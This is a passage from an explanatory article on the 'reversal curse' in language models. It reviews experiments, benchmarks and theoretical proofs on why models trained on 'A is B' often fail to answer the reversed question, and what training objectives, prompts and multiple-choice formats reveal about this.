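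This resembles the reversal curse in a commercial product, and the example has become the best-known illustration of it. It is much weaker evidence than the first experiment, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from it tentative. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences about the Cruise family GPT-4 trained on, or in which order. The sample also includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the parent question correctly, so its score on that question is 100% by construction. If the researchers had started with a list of parents and kept the pairs for which GPT-4 could name the child, the selection would have favoured the other direction.

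Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to give out information about private individuals, which made it less likely to answer questions about people such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues tested this with Llama-1 models that had received no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A slightly different question might still have raised the scores.

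The hardest problem to remove is that the celebrity is famous and the parent usually isn't. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) examines how much this matters, using the open model OLMo2-32B and counts of how often each entity occurs in pretraining data. The model did better on the forward statement when a fact linked a common subject (more than 100,000 occurrences) to a rare object, and better on the backward statement when the subject was rare and the object common. The gap tended to shrink as the rarer entity became more common, and there was no significant difference when both were common.

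So the easier direction depends on which of the two things in a fact is better known. The parent questions fit this pattern, because a film star is better known than the star's mother. Order may still be the underlying cause, since an article about a film star is likely to name the star before the mother. But a model may also have learned less about people who rarely appear in its training data, whatever the order. The celebrity experiment can't separate these explanations, but the first experiment can, because its names and descriptions were invented and the researchers controlled how often, and in which order, the new facts appeared.

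Allen-Zhu and Li ran a test on GPT-4 that has a similar weakness. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. But the preceding sentence doesn't restate the given one, and most people who know the novel well would also struggle to recite it backwards. The researchers therefore added tasks with Chinese idioms and poems that they think many Chinese secondary-school graduates would find easy. GPT-4 also had great difficulty with the reversed versions of these. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the GPT-4 results as illustrations and base their argument on the invented biographies.

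### Where the effect stands in 2026

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, so their percentages are of historical interest, but the controlled result behind them has held up. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), the researchers paired real names at random to make 100 invented couples and fine-tuned a language model on questions about only one direction of each marriage. Accuracy on the other direction stayed at zero throughout training, and a parallel test with parents and children gave the same result. Adding another type of training sentence, which does not state the reversed fact, raised accuracy to nearly 50%.

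Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods on four reversal benchmarks and found that a model answers reversed questions only if training explicitly requires it to predict the entity that comes first in the forward statement. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, still treat the failure to answer reversed questions as a basic limitation of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They say their design is the first to overcome it without using specialised data or letting the model use later text.

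The best measurement of whether users of current chatbots would notice the reversal curse comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article mentions the band first, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

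The design deals with several problems in the celebrity experiment. Calderon and colleagues used a search engine to discard questions with more than one right answer, and added detail where a reversed question would otherwise be ambiguous. For example, several films could have opened at a given festival, so the reversed question also names the director. They asked every question in two wordings and took eight replies to each. They counted a fact as known in a given direction only if more than half of the gradable replies to each wording were right.

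They also checked whether each model had stored each fact, by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and asking it to supply the rest. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions about 74%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. The storage check requires the same answer as the direct question, so it might favour that direction, but the gap remained when they included all the facts. It also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

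None of the 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and questions in everyday language showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This matches the influence scores, which fell when the order of a sentence was reversed but not when it was reworded.

The drop from 82.9% to 74% is far smaller than the collapse to zero in the controlled experiments. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Calderon and colleagues know which entity comes first in the Wikipedia article but not how other pages state the fact. If GPT-5 had been trained on every fact in one order only, the controlled results suggest it would answer very few reverse questions correctly. Its score of 74% suggests that the training data contained most of these facts in both orders, or gave it some other way to reach the answer. Berglund and colleagues had already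 noted that large, varied training sets may mask the reversal curse, and that rarely mentioned facts are the most exposed to it.

Rarity also matters a great deal for current models, apart from order. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth, counting both direct and reverse questions. This difference is larger than the one between direct and reverse questions for GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues do not report how the two effects combine, so the size of the reversal gap for obscure facts is still unclear.

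The figures for GPT-5 above are for replies without thinking, the intermediate text a model can generate before it answers. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions, reaching roughly 95%, and 19 points on reverse ones, reaching roughly 93%. This cut the gap from nine points to two. Multiple-choice versions of the questions showed no disadvantage for the reverse direction even without thinking.

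Intermediate text can help, as in an example from Allen-Zhu and Li. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number. Each step follows an order common in the training data, because Bible texts on the web give the numbers both before and after the verses. A model looking for the celebrity child of a little-known parent might similarly list likely people and recall the parents of each, although nobody has shown that GPT-5 does this.

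Thinking narrowed the gap for most of the 13 models but not for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with up to 27 billion parameters. Google had not trained these models to think before answering, so Calderon and colleagues could only prompt them to write out their steps. The Gemma models are also smaller than the commercial ones, so it is unclear whether training or size explains the difference.

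## The view that next-token training explains the asymmetry

Next-token training on a fact stated as "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A, but not A from B. The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is that this missing training is its only cause. If this is correct, larger models and more text in the same order will not help, but an objective that trains both predictions will.

### One probability, two ways to split it

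Let x₁ be a name and x₂ a description. The probability that the two occur together is their joint probability, and the chain rule of probability splits it in two equivalent ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

Each way of splitting the joint probability of a name x₁ and a description x₂ is a factorization. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Factorization Curse* that next-token training on text with the name first raises only the product p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁). The other product, p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂), requires the probability of the name given the description, which the network computes from a different input. Training does not force the two products to agree. A model has the factorization curse if it gives the same text different probabilities under the order it trained on and another order. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders. Counting each word as one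 token, the eight-word sentence about Valentina Tereshkova has 40,320, and next-token training uses one of them.

The reversal curse is then a special case of a wider problem. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of soccer players in which each entry lists the player's name, then statistics and nationality. A model could memorise every entry perfectly and still invent names when a user asks for players of a certain nationality, because it was never trained to predict names from attributes.

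The mismatch is consistent with the laws of probability and is a fault only because both sentences state the same fact. In a sense, the forward predictions already contain the reverse answer, because Bayes' rule makes p(x₁ | x₂) proportional to p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₁). Suppose there are only two names, both equally likely, and the model gives the description a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Given the description, the first name then has a probability of 0.9. A researcher could work this out by trying every name in turn, but a model that answers immediately does not.

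The view also doesn't depend on reading from left to right. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the objective has no preferred direction, and cites studies in which models trained from scratch on fully reversed text matched the learning curves of models trained on normal text. On the factorization account, the asymmetry arises because each text trains only one order, whichever it is.

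### Why reversing the tokens does not help

Training a model on every text backwards as well as forwards may not correct the asymmetry, even if missing practice causes it. Kitouni and colleagues predicted this and tested it with invented pairs of a key and a value, each made of two unique tokens. After training on "t₀ t₁ : t₂ t₃", a model had to give the value when shown the key, or the key when shown the value. A standard left-to-right model scored 100% when asked for the value and 0% when asked for the key. Adding the token-by-token reversal of every sequence to the training data left both scores unchanged.

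Reversing the text token by token fails for answers of several tokens because it also reverses the order within the answer. The reversed text, "t₃ t₂ : t₁ t₀", trains the model to produce t₁ and then t₀, but the query needs t₀ first. A reversed copy of the Astrobia sentence would teach the model to say "Pfaff Zorald" instead of "Zorald Pfaff". Reversal works for single-token answers, or if someone first identifies the names and phrases and moves each as a unit, which is hard to do for ordinary text.

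The older BERT models' training method, which hides a fixed share of the tokens and trains the model to fill them in, also did poorly. With 15% of the tokens hidden, it scored 21% and 22% in the two directions. Kitouni and colleagues explain that when a mask covers only part of a name, the model practises completing the name from the visible part. Varying the hidden share at random from none to all scored 100% in both directions.

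These results support the claim that a signal running from B to A is not enough unless it trains the whole answer, in the order in which the model must produce it.

### The WikiReversal test

Invented tokens are far from real text, so Kitouni and colleagues also built a test from Wikipedia called WikiReversal. They started with 1.3 million passages with labelled entities and relations, and kept only facts whose first entity appears before the second in the passage. They dropped facts whose questions would have more than one answer in the dataset, and relations with fewer than 500 examples. This left 42,479 facts. One of these is that the Italian financier Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino. The forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the backward question is "Who was born in Laurino?".

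Each model trained on all the passages and 80% of the questions, then was tested on the other 20% without the passages in its prompt. Three models had about 100 million parameters and learned from scratch. The fourth was Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text.

| Model | Objective | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | next token | 21% | 5.2% |
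| Small model | next token | 14% | 4.3% |
| Small model | fixed share of tokens hidden | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Small model | random share of tokens hidden | 11% | 7.9% |

Both next-token models did three to four times better on forward questions than on backward ones. The model trained with a random share of the text hidden did only 1.4 times better on forward questions, and it had the best backward score. Mistral's backward accuracy was about the same at the start of fine-tuning as at the end, so the passages seem to have taught it almost nothing that helped with backward questions. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that its 5.2% backward accuracy came from facts that its earlier training text had stated in the other order.

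The test has weaknesses. All the scores are low, and the backward questions look harder in themselves. Many people were born in Laurino, even if the dataset contains only one, and a model that names another is marked wrong. A person's name also often hints at a country, which narrows down the birthplace, but a birthplace helps little in guessing a name. The randomly masked model answered the same questions and had only a small gap, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. That model's architecture differed from the others', but Kitouni and colleagues also ran their experiments with one architecture for all the objectives and report consistent results.

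A second version of the test split the forward and backward questions into training and test sets separately, so that a model could be trained on one question about a fact and tested on the opposite one. The randomly masked model rose to 66% forward and 46% backward. The small next-token model stayed low on backward questions, at 6.2%, as the factorization account predicts. But its forward score doubled from 14% to 28%, and it is unclear why. If the two directions are independent, training on "Who was born in Laurino?" followed by the name should not help the model predict the town from the name. Other differences between the runs might explain the rise, which Kitouni and colleagues do not discuss.

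### Changing the objective and keeping the model

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models differ in other ways too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a family of language models that can be trained with two objectives, next-token prediction and blank infilling. Blank infilling hides a span of text and has the model generate it after reading the text on both sides.

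GLM models were fine-tuned on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities, with the name first in each fact. Both objectives used the same model, data and training settings.

| Model | Objective in fine-tuning | Name given, description asked | Description given, name asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
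| GLM, 10 billion parameters | next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |

This is the strongest evidence for the view, since changing the objective raised accuracy on the flipped questions from complete failure to a high level. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama, which is normally trained only to predict the next token, to a similar objective, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 0% to about 70%.

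GLM used blank infilling throughout its pretraining, so it had long practice in predicting words from later text. Yet when it then learned new facts by next-token prediction, it scored 0% on reversing them. The earlier practice did not carry over to new facts, and reversal depended on the objective used when the model learned each fact.

The remedy also failed in one case. When the training sentences put the description first and the test gave the name and asked for the description, every model scored below 2%, whatever its training objective, a result Lv and colleagues call perplexing. Their two-way training did make the correct description more probable, but rarely by enough for the model to produce it. They suggest that models have learned from ordinary text that a person has many true descriptions, so a name alone doesn't determine which one to give.

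Kitouni and colleagues' point about partly hidden phrases offers another possible explanation. The adapted Llama objective hid each token with a probability of 15%, so it would hide a whole three-token name about once in 300 passes, but a whole ten-token description only about six times in a billion. The model would nearly always see part of the description it was filling in, and so would get almost no practice in producing one from the name alone. Neither paper tests this. Lv and colleagues conclude that the objective is one of several contributing factors, which fits their results better than calling it the only cause.

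A small translation test is another reason for caution. Llama was fine-tuned on 100 phrases with the Chinese first and the English second, then tested from English to Chinese. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 63% after ordinary next-token training. The 12 extra correct answers could reflect some transfer to the other order, or the model may only have learned the expected form of answer.

### The proof that the weights are asymmetric

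The experiments so far show that next-token training fails to teach the reverse direction, but not what happens inside the network. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove for two very simple models that raising the weight from A to B need not raise the weight from B to A.

The first is a bilinear model, which reads one word and predicts the next. Each word has a fixed embedding of d random numbers. The score of word y after word x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a d × d matrix that holds everything the model learns. The training data contain pairs such as an author and a book. All pairs but one appear in both orders, and the remaining pair appears only as (x, y). The model is then tested on predicting x after y.

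Leaving aside a small correction for the other words, one training step on (x, y) adds a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ. The forward score xᵀΘy rises in proportion to (x·x)(y·y), which is about 1. The reverse score yᵀΘx rises in proportion to yᵀ(xyᵀ)x = (x·y)². Random embeddings with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so x·y is close to zero. With 1,000 dimensions, (x·y)² averages 1/1,000, so the forward score rises about a thousand times as much as the reverse score.

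Zhu and colleagues prove that this gap lasts throughout training. If L is the loss on the training data, L_rev is the loss on the reversed pair, and t is time, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if d is large enough. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the loss on the reversed pair is still at least 93% of where it began. The proof requires small random starting weights, or a pretrained matrix that gives each new pair roughly the probability of a random guess. It also requires an enormous d. For ten pairs and a vocabulary of 100 words, the stated bound exceeds 10¹⁴. Zhu and colleagues report that in their experiments d only had to be of the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

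The second model is a transformer with one layer that reads three-token sentences. "A → B" states a fact and "B ← A" states its reverse, where the arrows are two special tokens for a relation and its inverse. Again most pairs appear in both orders. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that each token's embedding is independent of every other's, and that the arrow can't attend to itself. The probability of the third token then depends on a single row of a matrix Y:

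p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y[x₁, x₃]) / Σᵥ exp(Y[x₁, v])

where v runs over the vocabulary. Training on "A → B" raises Y[A, B]. The reverse question starts with B, so it depends on row B, which stays at zero if B never came first in the training data. The probability of the trained direction approaches one, and the probability of the reverse never rises above 1/M for a vocabulary of M tokens, which is a random guess.

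The formula also shows a limit of the proof. The arrow x₂ appears on the left side of the formula but not on the right, so this model gives the same prediction after "A →" as after "A ←" and can't represent that the arrows are inverses. The theorem explains why such a model can't reverse a fact, but a model that could represent the inverse relation might behave differently.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* partly closes this gap. In that paper's model, the relation does affect the prediction, and the inverse relation has exactly the opposite embedding to the forward one. The model also splits the single learned matrix into two factors, as real transformers do. Even so, training on forward facts alone leaves the right answer to a reverse question exactly tied with the other candidates. (The same paper proves that adding sentences of the form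 "A is A" breaks the tie.)

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 invented pairs, 140 of them in both orders and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 reversed ones. They also measured the model's score for each entity following each other entity. The scores were large in every direction included in training and close to zero in the directions left out. These results match what the theory predicts for a one-layer model, although the proof does not guarantee them for a 24-layer one.

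A researcher could force the weights to be symmetric or choose a loss that treats both orders alike. Zhu and colleagues object that either change would cause over-reversal. Kitouni and colleagues measured this kind of error with chains of three entities, in which swapping the wrong pair gives a false statement. When they added copies with the entities swapped, the model made the false inference 44% of the time. Marking the swapped copies with extra tokens reduced the rate to zero.

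### A worked example

An invented model, which comes from none of these papers, connects the proof to the influence scores for the Astrobia sentences. It has a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the score of word y after word x is

score(y after x) = W[x, y] + c[y]

W[x, y] is the link from x to y, and c[y] is the model's tendency to produce y whatever came before. The first word of a document has nothing before it, so its score is c[y] alone. All the numbers start at zero, so every word initially has a probability of 1/1,000.

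Let D be the description, such as "the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", and N the name, each treated as one word. The query is D followed by N, and only the prediction of N counts. A document's influence is the dot product of the gradient of the query's log-probability and the gradient of the document's log-probability. This omits the inverse curvature matrix in the full formula.

When the model predicts y after x, the gradient of the log-probability of y is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 with respect to c[y], and −0.001 with respect to c[v] for every other word v. The gradient for row x of W has the same values. The gradient for every other row of W is zero, because the prediction doesn't use those rows.

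Step 2 is to take the dot product of two such lists. If both predictions are of the same word, the result is 0.999² + 999 × 0.001² = 0.999. If they are of different words, it is 2 × 0.999 × (−0.001) + 998 × 0.001² = −0.001.

**Step 3: the query.** Its gradient is the list for N, once in row D of W and once in c.

The document "D N" contains two predictions. Predicting D at the start involves only c and contributes −0.001. Predicting N after D matches the query in both row D and c, and each match contributes 0.999. The total for the document is 1.997.

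"N D" also contains two predictions. Predicting N at the start matches the query in c and contributes 0.999. Predicting D after N uses c, where it contributes −0.001, and row N of W, which the query doesn't use. The total is 0.998. "N" alone contains only the first prediction and scores 0.999.

| Document | Through the link from D (row D of W) | Through the word tendencies (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
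| "D N" | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.997 |
| "N D" | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| "N" | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Flipping the document removes all the influence that passes through the link from D. The remaining influence comes from the name itself, and deleting the description changes the score by only 0.001. In the Astrobia test, the flipped sentence also had some influence, and the bare name had almost the same amount. As in the test, the toy model gives near-zero scores to the description alone (−0.001) and to a document of two unrelated words (−0.002).

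The calculation covers only the first step of training, but the result holds for the rest of it. Suppose the model trains on thirty documents of the form "N D", each with a different name and description. No word follows any description, so the descriptions' rows of W stay at zero however long training continues. The model's scores after a description therefore depend only on c and are the same for all thirty, so a name scores no higher after its own description than after any other. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found when they compared the correct name with a random one. Adding other pairs in both orders does not help, because each pair changes only its own rows.

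### What the example leaves out

The toy model's main omission is shared parameters. A rewording of the description is a separate word, D′, with its own row of W, so the document "D′ N" scores 0.998, the same as the flipped document. The toy model reproduces the drop in influence from flipping but wrongly predicts the same drop from rewording. In the Astrobia test, rewordings kept their influence.

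A real network represents two phrases with the same meaning in similar ways, so training on one changes the prediction after the other. If D and D′ shared a row in the toy model, "D′ N" would score 1.997. The measured pattern thus suggests that large models share parameters when reading different phrases for the same office, but share few between reading a name and producing it. In the bilinear model, the reverse score rises by (x·y)², so any overlap between the embeddings x and y would transfer some learning to the reverse order.

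Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts that a model trained on "A → B" and "B → C" as separate facts can't go directly from A to C, and their experiments on multi-layer models match this prediction. But when all three entities in a chain shared a token, the model did learn to go from A to C, because it could pick up the pattern in the tokens. This test involved chains rather than reversals, so it is only suggestive. It does mean that a theory that assumes unrelated embeddings can overstate how isolated facts are in a model whose embeddings carry meaning.

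The toy model also lacks depth. It reads only one word at a time, so it can't reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that their multi-layer models could do this after training on sentences that contain both orders.

The third omission is pretraining. The toy model starts with no knowledge, while a real model has already been trained on an enormous number of facts in both orders before it is trained on a new one. Pretraining couldn't help the bilinear model learn the reverse of a new fact, because a step on (x, y) moves Θ in nearly the same direction whatever the model learned before. In a deep network, earlier training could in principle make a step on "A is B" also strengthen the reverse, and neither the toy model nor the proofs rule this out.

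### Testing the view

If the training objective causes the asymmetry, a model should be able to reverse facts when training includes a signal to predict A from B, and fail when it does not. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested both predictions. They took two training methods that hide parts of a text and had produced correct reversals, and changed them only so that the entity that comes first in the forward statement was never hidden. The model therefore never had to predict that entity from what follows.

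| Test | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with a masked copy in front | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models still trained on both sides of the text, so access to later words was not enough by itself.

The other half of the prediction holds less well, because a signal from B to A was necessary in these experiments but often not sufficient. On the invented symbols, the masked language model did not reliably reverse facts when training hid only the first entity. It succeeded consistently only when training hid both entities at different times. Token-by-token reversal also failed, as did blank infilling on description-first data.

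The harder problem for the view is that models do not learn to reverse facts from examples. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained next-token models from scratch on all but 200 of the 40,000 possible statements made from 1,000 entities and 20 relations and their inverses. The missing statements were all reversals of facts that the models saw in the forward direction. The models saw the other 19,800 facts in both orders, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was still near 0%.

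The next-token objective doesn't explain the asymmetry on its own. A model that had learned the rule could predict the second statement of a fact as soon as it had seen the first, which would lower its loss. A model could also reach a near-zero loss by memorising every statement separately. The two solutions score equally well on the training data, so which one a model reaches depends on its architecture and on how gradient descent changes its weights. The proofs by Zhu and colleagues address this for one-layer models, in which memorising is practically the only option.

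Missing practice also can't explain the failure by itself, because models usually answer reworded questions well even though next-token training never practises the exact wording, such as "Who led Astrobia first?" The view therefore needs a second claim, that what a model learns about a word as an input carries over to similar inputs but not to predicting that word as an output. One version of this claim is based on the asymmetry of the weights, though the evidence for it in large pretrained models is indirect.

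The Identity Bridge result also conflicts with the strictest form of the view. Zhu and colleagues write that B might have to follow A in the same training sequence before a model can predict B from A. The language model trained with the added "A is A" sentences answered nearly half of its reverse questions without meeting that condition. Its training objective was still ordinary next-token prediction, so the objective alone does not make reversal impossible.

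## The view that models learn the meaning but cannot recall it backwards

A model that scores near zero on flipped questions may still have learned the fact. On this view, training on "A is B" teaches a model that A and B belong together, and often what the relation between them means, but the model can recall this only when starting from A. Researchers who hold this view accept that next-token training runs in one direction, but deny that the failure shows a lack of understanding.

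This view can be tested. If a model has learned a fact and only lacks a way to recall it in reverse, it should be able to answer the reversed question when the prompt gives it a way to retrieve the fact.

### Choosing from a list

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions to give models a route to the answer. They fine-tuned six open chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, leaving out the group whose facts appear in both orders. They then asked about every celebrity in both directions, using an open question and a multiple-choice question with four options from the same set. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

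| Training documents | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name given, description asked | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | description given, name asked | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | name given, description asked | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | description given, name asked | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The ranges cover the six models. The open scores measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply, so the 5–11% may reflect little more than words that many descriptions share.

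After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, yet they usually picked it from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a "backward recall deficiency" than a failure to understand that the name and the description refer to the same person. However, some of the correct choices may have been guesses. If a model guessed whenever it did not know the answer, a multiple-choice score of 65% would mean it knew about 53% of the answers, and a score of 78% would mean it knew about 71%.

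Lin and colleagues argue that the models' results can't be fully explained by their choosing the name that had occurred near the description in training. The description-first documents put names and descriptions together just as often, and there the models did no better than guessing.

That rules out undirected co-occurrence, but a one-way association would still explain the result. When the question lists four names, a model can recall the description that followed each name in training and compare it with the one given. This only requires recall from name to description, the order used in training. Similarly, a printed telephone directory is nearly useless for finding out who a number belongs to, unless someone suggests four names to look up.

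The scores after description-first training are harder to explain simply. These models could write the correct name from the description 85–94% of the time, but chose at random when the same name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description and names appeared only as options, the models wrote a fact with a name as its subject in 71–97% of cases.

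In one example, a Llama model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another option, was the composer and chose him. If models begin from the names, training on text that puts the description first leaves them with nothing to recall. In the middle and later layers of the two Llama 2 models, a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affected the answer was also higher for names than for descriptions.

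The bias persisted when Lin and colleagues extended training on the description-first facts from 3 to 20 passes, and accuracy stayed near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions with answers about other celebrities improved scores only for the celebrities in those questions. So the models had the fact in a form that worked for one kind of question but failed for another that looks easier, which is a difficulty for the view that they learned the meaning of the sentence.

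### Scoring names that the prompt leaves out

If the telephone-directory explanation is right, four candidate names will help only if they are in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this prediction in a Google DeepMind study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities, gave it a description, and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, the correct one and three others. None of the four names appeared in the prompt.

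The fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from random choice. It always preferred names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever the description it was given. This preference would hide a small gain for the correct name, so the result doesn't prove that training left no trace in the reverse direction. But narrowing the choice to four names was not enough on its own for the model to pick the correct one. The two studies differ in model, data and scoring, but the contrast suggests that Lin and colleagues' models succeeded because the names were in the prompt.

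When the researchers put the entire training set in Gemini's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it, its accuracy on questions that reversed the facts was close to perfect. Berglund and colleagues had shown the same with a single fact in the prompt, but here the model had to find the relevant sentence among 3,600.

The contrast between prompt and weights is less clear when the words are unfamiliar. The researchers wrote a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the contradictory version. The model still did better with the comparisons in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy from the prompt fell considerably. Reversing a sentence in the prompt therefore depends partly on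 how familiar its words are, which would not be the case if the model relied only on understanding the relation.

The other result is that fine-tuning sometimes did produce reversals. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about the hierarchy. After fine-tuning on these articles, Gemini scored above chance on reversed statements. The researchers suggest that the model used other facts to do this. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may assign a high probability to "eagles are a type of bird" because it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. This is inference by association from several sentences, so it gives little support to the idea that the model stored the original sentence in a reversible form.

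### Inverting the relation while keeping the order of names

Many flipped questions change both the order of the names and the relation word. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separated these two changes by asking four kinds of question about each fact.

| Question after training on "A is the father of B" | Answer | Relation word | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is the father of who?" | B | same | matched |
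| "Who is the son of A?" | B | inverse | matched |
| "Who is the father of B?" | A | same | flipped |
| "B is the son of who?" | A | inverse | flipped |

If the model lacks the inverse relation, it should fail the two questions that use "son", but if order is the obstacle, it should fail the two that ask for A.

The researchers generated groups of three invented people, each with a job. In each group, one pair had an inverse relation, such as father and son or husband and wife, and another pair had a symmetric one, such as friend. The text for the training groups stated both relations in both directions, so that a model could learn how the relation words correspond. The text for 500 evaluation groups stated them in only one direction. Each fact appeared in one of four sentence patterns, all of which put A before B. The researchers shuffled each group's sentences to form paragraphs, usually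 ten different ones per group.

They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model from scratch on all these paragraphs, then fine-tuned it only on questions and answers about the training groups.

With 2,000 training groups, accuracy on "Who is the son of A?" rose above 95%, although no sentence had called B the son of A. Accuracy was far lower on flipped questions, whether they used the original relation word or the inverse. On questions like "Who is the father of B?", it peaked at about 50%.

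Symmetric relations serve as a control. "Friend" is its own inverse, so a model that had failed to learn inverses should still be able to reverse a friendship. In each order, the models scored about the same on friendships as on family relations. The researchers conclude that the models do learn what the relations mean and that reversal failures come from left-to-right processing. This agrees with the earlier four-model experiment on parents and children, in which the order of names affected the results much more than the choice of relation word.

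The 50% is puzzling because scores in other controlled experiments were near zero. The shuffling may explain the difference. A paragraph can give B's job before the sentence that begins with A, so the model must predict A's name after seeing B's. This gives the model some practice in going from B to A, even though no single sentence does.

### The sudden onset of the rule

The test of whether the models had learned a general rule used people who appeared nowhere in training. The prompt stated a relation and left its inverse for the model to complete, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Accuracy was near 0% with 2,000 training groups, then climbed steeply to 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones with 10,000 groups. When the same test was phrased as a question, accuracy jumped only after 20,000 groups and reached about 85%.

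Variety mattered as well as quantity. With 10,000 groups, accuracy on inverse relations was 13.5% with one paragraph per group, 66.6% with five and 95% with ten. A pretrained GPT-2, trained further on the same text, behaved similarly. Its accuracy stayed below 40% up to 30,000 groups and reached 99% at 50,000. Accuracy on a harder rule, that a father's father is a grandfather, was still near 0% with 50,000 groups and reached 47.6% with 100,000. The researchers describe these jumps as phase transitions, and think that the model switches from memorising co-occurrences to using a reusable rule.

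However, the model did not learn the rule and the stored facts together. At 2,000 groups, it answered "Who is the son of A?" almost perfectly but could not complete the inverse for new people in the prompt. At 200,000 groups, it did well on new people in the prompt but scored less than 5% on the stored facts. The researchers attribute that low score to limited capacity, since the model had far more names to memorise and adding layers raised the score substantially.

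A model without the rule must have succeeded at 2,000 groups some other way, and the data allow a shortcut. In the evaluation groups' sentences, each name is followed by at most one other person. A model could therefore answer "Who is the son of A?" by giving the person who follows A and ignoring the word "son". Questions about friends allow the same shortcut. The high score shows that the model could use a stored pairing to answer a new question, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the inverse relation.

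The prompt test has a similar gap, because the prompt names two people and the answer is always the one the incomplete sentence has not just mentioned. The researchers acknowledge that "shallow matching" might solve some of these questions. The relation word would matter if the prompt named a third person, or if some of the people in the evaluation had two relatives.

### Jobs and the diffusion comparison

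The researchers offer two further pieces of evidence that order is the obstacle. The first concerns jobs, which the training sentences state in both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef". Accuracy on "forward" and "reverse" questions about jobs was nearly identical, which they take as a sign that showing both orders removes the gap. But the forward questions ("A's job is what?") and the reverse questions ("What is the job of A?") both give the person and ask for the job. They differ in grammar but not in the direction of recall, so scores would probably be similar even if the training text had always put the person first.

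The second is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore randomly hidden words from the text on both sides. The researchers built it by removing the left-to-right restriction from the same 12-layer network. It answered forward and flipped questions about people almost equally well at every amount of training data, doing about 4% better on the flipped ones on average. They suggest that flipped questions were slightly easier because the known name is right beside the gap.

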